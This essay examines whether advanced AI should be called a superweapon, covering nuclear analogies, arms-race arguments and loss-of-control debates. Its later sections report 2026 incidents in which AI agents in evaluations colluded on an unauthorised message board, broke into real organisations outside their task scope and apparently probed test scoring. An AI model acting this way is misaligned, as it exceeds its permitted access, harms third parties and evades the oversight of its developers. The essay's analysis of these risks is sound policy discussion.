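# Calling Advanced AI a Superweapon: The Dispute over the Words and Their Effect on Policy

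## Superweapon, strategic asset and nuclear analogy: where the words come from

Heads of AI companies, politicians and defence strategists often describe advanced artificial intelligence in the language of weapons. Some call it a superweapon, and many compare it with the atomic bomb. Others call it a strategic asset, meaning something so important to a nation's security or wealth that the state will not leave it to the market. People who disagree about these words usually also disagree about who may build such systems, who may buy the chips they run on, and whether a private company may ever refuse the military.

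On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used a nuclear analogy to argue against chip exports. He attacked the US government's move to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) covers the interview. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) has a longer version of the remark, in which the seller also brags that Boeing made the casings.

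About six weeks later, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over what the military could do with its models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been talking about chips, but the technology analyst Ben Thompson used his analogy to argue about state control of the company itself. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, which Gruber (2026) quoted on his weblog on 2 March, Thompson asked what follows "if we take Amodei's analogy literally". He argued that no government would let a private firm own nuclear weapons and dictate terms to the armed forces, so a firm that says it is building the equivalent of such weapons should expect the state to subdue it. The economics writer Noah Smith agreed within days in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, where he used the word "superweapon".

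### AGI, superintelligence and two words for technology

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is loosely defined as AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how one might tell that AGI is a single crash programme away, defines it more strictly as broad, flexible systems at or above human level in every cognitive domain. A system that writes software better than nearly any engineer but cannot run a small shop might meet the first definition but would not meet the second. Two people can therefore agree about everything such a system does and still disagree about whether AGI exists yet, and so about whether a policy written for AGI already applies.

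Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive field, a definition close to the wording in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). *Roadmap to a Roadmap* gives two reasons why people move from talking about AGI to talking about superintelligence. A machine with human-level understanding would keep the advantages computers already have, so it would be superhuman in many areas from the start. It might also improve its own design, then use the improved version to improve it again, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Both reasons are conjectures about what would follow AGI, and neither makes the two terms synonyms. Some military writing treats them as synonyms anyway. The Marine Corps University article *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, for example, opens its definition with "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence".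 A reader who accepts this will think that superintelligence, the more alarming prospect, is as close as AGI.

A general-purpose technology is one that people use and improve across the whole economy, with electricity as the standard example. The most common objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. According to the review, critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses nearly everywhere. For the same reason, scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, though they accept that it could contain one.

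Unlike "superweapon", the term "dual-use" allows for peaceful uses. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for technology with both civilian and military applications, while Hatz uses it for technology that can bring great benefit and great harm. Read generously, the second definition covers ordinary tools such as knives, so the term proves little on its own, but it does put AI in the same category as uranium, which fuels reactors and bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues make that comparison explicitly. They reject comparisons with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press because these "fail to emphasize the grave national security implications of AI". This argument is about what a comparison should emphasize, and it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the implications are so grave.

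### The superweapon before AI

Merriam-Webster dates the word *superweapon* to 1914 and defines it as "an extremely powerful weapon", which is broad enough to include a medieval trebuchet. The oldest quotation in the SF Dictionary's entry for *super-weapon* comes from a Huddersfield newspaper of June 1918, in which a speaker says the country was right to trust in "those super-weapons", meaning tanks.

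Science fiction gave "superweapon" a stricter sense, the one that matters for AI: a weapon so destructive or decisive that it overturns the balance of power by itself. Much of the present argument about AI had already been published as entertainment before the first hydrogen bomb test. In a 1939 story by E. E. Smith, two hostile sides each wait for the invention that will bring an "overwhelming advantage", but their spies are so good that neither side is likely to finish it unnoticed. In 1948 a reader wrote to a pulp magazine to complain that a scientist who destroys his own super-weapon achieves little, since somebody else was bound to make the same discovery soon. In a 1950 story by Kurt Vonnegut, a character announces that, as "the first superweapon with a conscience", he is removing himself from the national stockpile.

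The belief that a new weapon will end war and spread American ideals is older than the word "superweapon". Franklin's *War Stars*, a cultural history first published in 1988, traces the belief's recurrence in America, beginning with Robert Fulton, the steamboat builder. Fulton promised that his submarine, torpedo and steam warship would help end war, ignorance and poverty, and he called all three inventions defensive. The title page of his 1810 book *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions* carries the motto "The Liberty of the Sea will be the Happiness of the Earth." Franklin finds the same expectation attached to the strategic bomber, the atomic bomb and "Star Wars", the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s.

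The Kirkus Reviews (1988) reviewer thought that Franklin overdid it, finding significance even in a video game, but held that real-world cases such as the Strategic Air Command's motto, "Peace is our Profession", would have been enough without the novels. So the pattern of belief looks real, but it is weaker evidence about the next weapon, since repeated disappointment does not show that no invention could ever fulfil those hopes.

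The German "wonder weapons" of the Second World War are the clearest example of the hope failing. Nazi propaganda promised the public *Wunderwaffen* that would turn the war around. The most advanced of them to see heavy use was the V-2 ballistic missile. The Allies could not shoot down a V-2 in flight, but Germany still lost. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that wartime long-range rockets "baffled the defense", but that each one was expensive and struck a single inaccurate blow. Even an unstoppable weapon can decide a war only if it does enough damage, at a low enough cost, before the other side's armies arrive.

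That sentence comes from *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), Brodie's best-known chapter in *The Absolute Weapon*. He edited the book, which is about the atomic bomb. Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima. According to *Brodie and the Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he stopped working on sea power within days and began working on the bomb. The book's title suggests a superweapon in the full sense, but the chapter's argument is more careful.

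Brodie writes that the atomic bomb destroys a city no more thoroughly than TNT and incendiaries can, but in far less time. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, had claimed that it is by nature a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replies that this is true only if the attacker need not fear retaliation. An attacker who does fear it can expect to lose cities too, and Brodie thinks no victory is worth that. A good chance of retaliation, or the belief that there is one, is enough to deter an attack. This reasoning led to his famous conclusion about the military establishment, which had always existed to win wars: "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

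Brodie thought war was still possible despite the bomb. He looked for situations in which an attacker would have least to fear from retaliation, and the most obvious was a monopoly on the bomb. He expected the American monopoly to be short, and he called a concealed monopoly, in which one state secretly evades an agreed ban, one of the most disastrous situations imaginable for peace. On his account, even the "absolute weapon" upsets the balance of power chiefly while a single state holds it. Those who now call AI a superweapon are mostly thinking of the same situation, with one state or company in sole possession of superintelligence.

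### How the vocabulary reached AI

Specialists compared AI with nuclear weapons well before the public did. In 2020, *Roadmap to a Roadmap* cited earlier nuclear analogies and raised the possibility that the first state with AGI could gain geopolitical dominance. It also cautioned that the basic science of AGI seemed much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the Manhattan Project, a point later writers often omitted. In *Singularity Race*, a master's thesis, US Army major Hopkins (2022) treated artificial superintelligence as a "military revolution".

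The comparison reached a wide public in 2023. In May of that year, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The statement ranked AI among other dangers but did not call it a weapon. Even so, *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objected that equating AI with sudden nuclear attack brings back the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War. It preferred another nuclear analogy, nuclear winter, which is a slow and uncertain cascade through systems that everyone depends on. Also in 2023, Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation that inspects civil nuclear facilities. Their proposal drew on nuclear institutions rather than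 comparing the risks of AI and nuclear weapons.

The word "superweapon" seems to have entered discussions of AI from several sources. Chris Bail wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* of 20 March 2024 that generative AI "must seem like a superweapon" to people bent on stirring up conflict on the internet, and Merriam-Webster includes the line among its recent examples of the word. It is probably not the first such use, and it concerns propaganda rather than the balance of power.

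The military sense appeared at about the same time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" that the lead from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the line as an instance of "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner goes beyond comparing AI to nuclear weapons, since he argues that AI would defeat them. Also in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites that recommendation in describing how the idea of a race took hold in the United States.

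*Superintelligence Strategy* followed in 2025, with a section headed "Destabilization Through Superweapons". The superweapons in that section are things AI might help a state build, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure or a means of finding hidden submarines. The paper describes superintelligence itself as "not merely a new weapon". A year later, Smith applied the word "superweapon" directly to AI, referring to the AI agents that any member of the public can hire.

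The term "strategic asset" also spread and drew criticism. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of an AGI arms race turns AI companies into strategic assets, even though it is uncertain whether or when AGI is feasible. According to the paper, the label then justifies aggressive investment and helps the companies shape the rules that govern them. By January 2026, tech executives were using such language freely. According to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), the message from Davos was that AI is in effect another piece of firepower in the struggle between major economies.

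The US government then officially adopted one of the terms and changed its meaning. Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026) reports that President Trump announced the idea on 22 September 2026. A week later he signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, public communications and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*, the definition must reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier", which suggests that it will change as the technology does. In October Trump posted that the White House regards anyone who prefers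 the old term as an "enemy". Mediafax's *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale* printed the post in Romanian translation.

Before the order was signed, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised the problem that the term already referred to hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The federal government now applies it even to a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. The order's tone is promotional. Goel's *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'* (2026) quotes its reference to "limitless opportunities" for the American people. Senator Bernie Sanders has put forward a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the older sense. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that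 the bill's penalties would be on a par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

### Three claims in one word

Arms controllers have had similar trouble with a label before. According to *weapon of mass destruction / WMD /conventional weapon*, its author and his colleagues working on arms control at the Pentagon in the early 1990s tried to discourage the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". They reasoned that nuclear weapons were orders of magnitude more destructive than chemical or biological ones, and that a single label hid the difference.

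Someone who calls AI a "superweapon" may mean that it is very powerful, that it is a weapon, or that governments should control it as they control nuclear weapons. Any of these claims can be true without the others. Electricity is very powerful but is not a weapon. Rifles are weapons, but no international agency inspects rifle factories. The IAEA inspects civil reactors, which are not weapons, so OpenAI's 2023 proposal for a similar agency could be right even if AI is not a weapon.

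Smith's essay shows that someone who accepts the word still has much left to argue. He argues that AI agents will soon be more dangerous than guns or tanks, and asks why the law does not treat them accordingly. But he also notes that the public may own cars, which can kill a crowd, because the economy depends on them, and he grants that AI agents promise similarly large gains. His case then depends on a scenario in which a disturbed teenager gets an AI agent to procure a lethal virus, which deserves an answer whether or not anyone calls the agent a weapon.

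Thompson's argument depends on a different claim, that AI will become as powerful as nuclear weapons. He fears a private power base that rivals the state, so his argument would hold even if AI were not a weapon in any ordinary sense. He concedes that current models are "obviously not yet" a match for the US military, but he is arguing from the trajectory that Amodei himself predicts. Amodei's remark in Davos required a weaker claim, because it was only about which countries may buy the chips. A person can support such limits on many goods that nobody would think of nationalising.

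## Whether advanced AI fits the definition of a superweapon

Several separate conditions have to hold before anything can overturn the balance of power by itself, as a superweapon in the strict sense must, and AI meets some of them much better than others. Five are worth checking:

1. Purpose: somebody makes it in order to destroy.
2. Scale: it can kill or ruin on a mass scale.
3. Defence: the people it threatens cannot stop it, or cannot stop enough of it to matter.
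4. Obedience: it does what its holder wants.
5. Denial: its holder can keep others from getting one.

The V-2 rocket passed the defence test but failed the scale test. The atomic bomb passed the scale test, but Brodie expected it to fail the denial test before long. The comparison below applies the tests to six cases.

| | Purpose | Scale | Defence fails | Obedience | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
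| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Yes | Mostly; retaliation deters an attack but does not block it | Yes | Partly; the materials are hard to make |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes, if someone builds it as a weapon | Yes, if contagious | Largely; it spreads faster than a response | No; it infects its maker's side too | Weakly |
| Cyberattack tool | Often; defenders use many of the same tools | Rarely so far | Partly; owners can patch their systems | Mostly; some tools spread past their targets | Weakly; software is easy to copy |
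| Electricity grid | No | Only when it fails | Does not apply | Yes | Partly; most states can build one |
| 2026 frontier model, safeguards off | No | Possible, but nobody has shown it | Unclear; worse in biology than in computing | Not reliably | Perhaps for months |
| Hypothetical superintelligence | Not necessarily | Yes, by assumption | Probably, by assumption | Unknown | Unknown |

The hydrogen bomb comes closest to meeting every criterion, but even it may not meet the denial criterion, since the American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted four years. The electrical grid is included to test the argument that AI is a weapon because countries will soon be unable to do without it. A modern country cannot do without electricity, and a long blackout could kill a great many people, but nobody calls a power station a weapon. Dependence on AI therefore would not show that AI is a weapon.

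Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, plainly fail the purpose test because companies build them to write software and answer questions. They would not be superweapons if a destructive purpose were essential. But nobody built the airliners used on 11 September 2001 to destroy anything either, as Smith points out in Noahpinion, and people who call AI a superweapon mostly mean what it could do. That use of the word seems fair, but it weakens the case for applying the usual remedies for weapons, because banning a general-purpose technology, unlike banning nerve gas, would deprive the public of a great deal.

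All five tests also assume that the supposed weapon can be identified as a distinct object. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) describes AI risks as "systemic", arising more from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure than from any discrete technology. If that is right, a hostile state's model might matter less than what a country has connected its own models to.

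People who call advanced AI a superweapon disagree about whether it will obey its users and whether it can be kept from others. Some think AI will give one state a decisive strategic advantage (the monopoly claim), which requires that the AI obey and that rivals go without it. Others think AI agents will give individuals the means of mass destruction (the misuse claim), which requires that the agents obey whoever rents them and that nobody can keep them from the public. A third group thinks superintelligence will obey no one (the loss-of-control claim). These claims cannot all be true of the same system at the same time, but they could come true in turn, for instance if a state held a monopoly for a year before thieves stole the system.

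### One state gets there first

Aschenbrenner makes the monopoly claim most fully in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he predicts that superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon mankind has ever developed. He argues that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, whoever has it will command billions of automated researchers that never stop working. They would make decades of progress in military technology in a few years, and a country that far ahead would win its wars easily. A lead of a year or two, which would be useful in most technologies, would in AI become a lead of a generation in weapons.

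Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that better technology can bring easy victory. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had technology that he treats as 20 to 30 years ahead, including smart munitions, early stealth and better tank sights, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and 31 coalition tanks lost compared with more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

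Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, and a superweapon that worked only against countries without them would not change the balance among the great powers. Aschenbrenner proposes several ways to disarm a nuclear state. Better sensors might find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Swarms of tiny drones might slip in and sabotage the arsenal. Missile defence might stop whatever remained, with robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles, as a sign of what is possible.

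Stopping 99% of conventional warheads would be remarkable, but if 1% of 300 nuclear warheads got through, three would remain, each perhaps enough to destroy a city. By Brodie's reasoning, a good chance of that outcome is enough to deter an attack. The attacker would therefore need these methods to work almost perfectly on the first real attempt, and would need to be confident of this beforehand. Superintelligence might provide both the methods and the confidence, but the Gulf War is not evidence that it would.

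Manufacturing is another difficulty. The coalition had already built and trained with the weapons that gave it an advantage, whereas a billion newly designed drones would still have to be built. Aschenbrenner expects automated factories to close this gap. He also describes a quicker scenario in which a lead of only months is decisive and the leading side barely needs factories, because superhuman hacking shuts down the rival's forces and small drone swarms threaten the rival's leaders. This scenario avoids the manufacturing problem by relying more heavily on abilities that nobody has observed. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

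Amodei reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. If one country's military owned it and no other country had an equivalent, he thinks the others would have about as much chance as mice in a war against humans. He probably worries more about this than about terrorists. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those that might seize power this way, then democracies and AI companies, including ones like his own.

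The arguments above all assume that the system obeys. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's proposal that the US government take over the leading laboratories depends on AI remaining controllable, as well as on rapid progress and decisive military stakes. Dubach adds that research on deceptive behaviour by AI models undercuts Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

It is also doubtful that one country could deny advanced AI to its rivals. Aschenbrenner himself says that security at American laboratories is so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, add in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that rival states can match the best models within months, and that models open to the public trail the frontier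 by a few months at most. If that continues, nobody will get the lead of a couple of years that Aschenbrenner says would bring complete dominance. His quicker scenario would still be possible because it needs a lead of only months, but the leader would have to notice its advantage and decide to use it before rivals caught up.

### Everyone gets one

In Amodei's version of the misuse claim, an AI model could enable killing on a huge scale by coaching people who have the motive but lack the ability. This would require neither superintelligence nor a war between great powers. Amodei argues that few people now have both motive and ability, since a person able to release a plague is probably a disciplined scientist with a career to lose. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 14 people with nerve gas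 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of these attackers used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to their inability to make or obtain one.

The claim has four premises: some people want to kill enormous numbers of others, what stops them is mainly a lack of skill, AI can supply that skill despite its developers' safeguards, and defenders cannot adapt in time. The first is hard to deny, and the dispute is over the other three.

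Amodei himself raises what he considers the best objection, which is that a disturbed loner may not have the patience for a project that takes months even with expert help. A plague may also not appeal to someone with fantasies of military violence, since the attacker can't choose who is infected and might well catch it too. Amodei thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks somebody among millions of people is likely to try over several years, and he points out that organised terrorists are patient.

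Smith takes the claim further. He thinks it made little sense to call AI itself a weapon when it was only a chatbot, which could teach a person to do something terrible but could not do it. Agents can act, because they carry out long tasks on their own. His main example is an engineered virus, but he also imagines agents that crash cars, turn industrial robots on people or send military units false reports that they are under attack. He suspects the only reason the law does not treat agents as weapons is that nobody has yet used one for something horrible. But the absence of such an attack is also some evidence that carrying one out is harder than he thinks.

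Experiments can partly answer whether AI can supply the skill. Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed its models giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Anthropic's own tests are not independent evidence, although they led the company to add costly safeguards. Its filters that block answers about biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

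The one randomized trial in a real laboratory found less benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups then attempted a series of tasks like those virologists do. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, and the difference was well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

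That range includes Amodei's doubling but not his tripling, though Anthropic's measure differed from the trial's. The result is evidence against the misuse claim for beginners using the chatbots of summer 2025. It provides little evidence about the more capable models of 2026, which nobody seems to have tested in a comparable trial, and none about trained people. AI Frontiers' *We're Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI* (2026) criticizes that last gap, arguing that experts with AI assistance could be far more dangerous than the novices most studies examine. If so, the danger lies with a group that is smaller than Smith's teenagers and has more to lose.

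Amodei thinks biology favours the attacker, because a pathogen spreads by itself while detection, vaccines and treatment all have to be organised. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to write down, and that society can put obstacles at each of those points. One obstacle is screening orders for synthetic genes. Amodei supports this too, but he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that included a dangerous pathogen's sequence. United States federal law does not require screening, although it is cheap and a requirement would make Smith's scenario much less plausible.

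In computing, the evidence on the attackers' side is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that a model can attack a weakly defended network by itself, but it doesn't settle whether AI meets the defence test.

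Five months later, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities. Under the framework's 2025 edition, a Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. That ability is much closer to a superweapon than success against a practice network is. However, OpenAI rated its own product, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The misuse claim therefore depends on how long those refusals hold and how soon somebody publishes a comparable model without them. For the monopoly claim, the rating suggests that a state might gain a serious advantage in espionage and sabotage, which is still far short of being able to disable a nuclear arsenal.

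Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such tools will favour attackers for long. They point out that automated programs have for years been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws, and that anyone can download them. Defenders used these programs more effectively because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds could bring down large commercial websites in the early years of the internet, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are badly defended now. Amodei, too, thinks defence has some hope of keeping up in computing. A disagreement about how much harm attackers will do before defences catch up is much narrower than one about whether AI is a superweapon, and better funding for hospital security would help in either case.

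### Nobody holds it

Some of the people most frightened of superintelligence dislike the word "weapon" because a weapon has a user who controls it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill its builders along with everyone else. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, objects even to the phrase "arms race", because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He calls the competition a suicide race, in which both sides lose as soon as either reaches superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggests that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and the main example he can think of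 is a baby controlling its mother.

If nobody can safely have advanced AI, "superweapon" misdescribes the danger, because the word implies that the main concern is who gets it. Military leaders who hear AI described as the next hydrogen bomb will probably want to acquire it.

Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues from three premises that people will lose the ability to correct a sufficiently capable AI system. First, developers train AI systems rather than designing their workings as engineers design a car's, so building a more powerful system does not bring a better understanding of how to control it. Second, no known method makes a system reliably care about what people want, as opposed to acting as if it does. Third, a competent agent with almost any goal will find it useful to have more resources, more influence and protection from being switched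 off. Companies already show this pattern when the pursuit of profit leads them into lobbying and secrecy.

The essay cites ChatGPT's refusal to help with a poison as an early case of AI not doing what people ask. This example is weak because, as the essay grants, such refusals are deliberate, and a model that refuses does what its maker trained it to do. A better example would be a system that did something neither its users nor its makers wanted.

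Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to METR to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

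Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly, going back to April. A harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The UK institute then looked for similar behaviour under controlled conditions. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs without being asked. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

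These incidents are evidence for part of the loss-of-control claim. The agents at Hugging Face had a modest goal and pursued it by means that no one at OpenAI had approved, as the argument about useful resources predicts. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% does not suggest that the problem fades as models improve, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The incidents do not support the claim's last and largest premise, that people would be unable to stop such systems. OpenAI took about a week to find out about its agents, and then moved to contain them.

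The same incidents count against the monopoly claim, since an army wants weapons that stay under control during testing. But they don't compel anyone to accept Yudkowsky and Soares's position. Amodei, whose company had one of the failures, had already rejected both the idea that AI cannot go wrong unless someone tells it to and the idea that it must end up seeking power. He says the second idea rests on hidden assumptions, especially that a model will single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal, when in practice models pick up a mix of humanlike personalities from their training text. He worries that some of their odd behaviour will prove both persistent and destructive. He treats loss of control as a real risk of unknown size rather than predicting it, though most people would not accept such a risk in a weapon.

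### The case against an all-powerful machine

Sceptics dispute an assumption behind these arguments, that general intelligence exists and that enough of it brings almost unlimited power. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, challenges it in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), a notice of an earlier version from Mueller's own institute, lists three fallacies that he finds in stories of AI catastrophe. The first is that a machine can have a general intelligence like a human's. The second is anthropomorphism, which credits machines with desires and an instinct for self-preservation. The third is that superior calculation gives a machine power over physical resources and human institutions.

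The objection about power weakens the monopoly claim most. Even a brilliant plan needs factories, fuel, money and people who will cooperate, and Aschenbrenner's argument that clever research leads to world dominance assumes that AI will provide or bypass all of them. The objection barely weakens the misuse claim, because a virus or a piece of malicious software can do harm without control over institutions. An AI agent that helps somebody make either one also need not be generally intelligent.

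The defenders have a fair reply to the charge of anthropomorphism, because their argument does not require a machine that fears death. A system that is trying to complete a task, in the sense that a chess program tries to win, will do worse at the task if somebody switches it off, and training rewards doing well. Hugging Face had to clean up after the agents that broke into it, whether or not those agents wanted anything.

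Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, puts the chance that AGI appears by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, if AGI means one system that exceeds human abilities in all areas (*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay, 2025). He also thinks the stories about AGI contradict themselves. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, in which AI both determines the world's order and destabilises it, and leaves leaders unable to trust their intelligence while machines kill with great certainty. Lindsay says that anything can be derived from a contradiction, so people draw whatever conclusions they like from these stories.

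Some of these claims are compatible. Someone who doesn't know which will happen can consistently fear both that humanity will lose control of AI and that whoever controls it will rule everyone else. Keep The Future Human argues that an AGI nobody controls threatens every country and an AGI one country controls threatens its rivals, so those rivals have reason to fear it in either case. But Lindsay's complaint holds against anyone who makes all the claims at once. A speaker who warns that AI will make America supreme, that any teenager will be able to use it and that it will obey no one is describing at least two different futures, and should say which one a given policy is meant for.

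Lindsay also notes that AI companies, defence contractors and procurement offices all gain from stories of imminent superintelligence, and that rules written for safety can also keep out smaller competitors. These interests are a good reason to distrust the companies' statements and to look for outside evidence such as the UK institute's, but they cannot settle whether the statements are true. The sceptics' readers may have motives too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that a popular sceptical essay owes its success to readers who would like it to be true, and admits to being one of them.

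Military staff sometimes describe a decision as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Lindsay argues that machines help greatly with observing and acting, but that the goals and values guiding the whole loop remain as human as they were in the Bronze Age. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's line that "computers don't give a damn". If he is right, this is a strong argument against a superintelligence with plans of its own, but a much weaker one against calling AI a weapon. A hydrogen bomb has no goals or values either, and an AI system that left all the judgement to its holder would pass the obedience test better than any current model does.

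The sceptical essay that oliviahelens had in mind is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which makes their argument harder to dismiss than one that denies it. But they argue that capability leads to catastrophe only if people let capable systems acquire power, which they think people can prevent. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Machines easily beat humans at chess because speed matters so much in the game, and they expect few real-world tasks to be like that.

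If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, controlling advanced AI is a matter of ordinary engineering. They list many methods between the two extremes people tend to imagine, a perfectly well-behaved AI and a human who approves its every action. Operators can audit a system before release and monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what a task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit. Safety engineers have used such methods for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also think market pressure should help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying.

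The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the main disagreement is about what comes later. The project expects AI to start improving itself some time in the next two to ten years, in a loop that ends with systems so capable that any current list of things AI cannot do will no longer matter. If that happens, estimates based on people and AI working together will be of little use. But this argument relies heavily on a forecast. Lindsay thinks that exponential projections of this kind look precise but are full of dubious assumptions, and that anyone who accepts one gives up most of the ordinary ways of checking whether it is wrong.

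The intrusions of July 2026 are a more immediate test of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. The agents were supposed to be isolated but were not, and for days nobody noticed that they had a message board. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better isolation and monitoring, so they could call this a failure to do normal engineering. Their critics could answer that OpenAI had more reason and more money to do that engineering than nearly anyone, and that if market pressure were going to produce good control, it should have done so there first. The critics have the stronger argument, at least against relying on the market, but Narayanan and Kapoor also say that regulation should fill the gaps.

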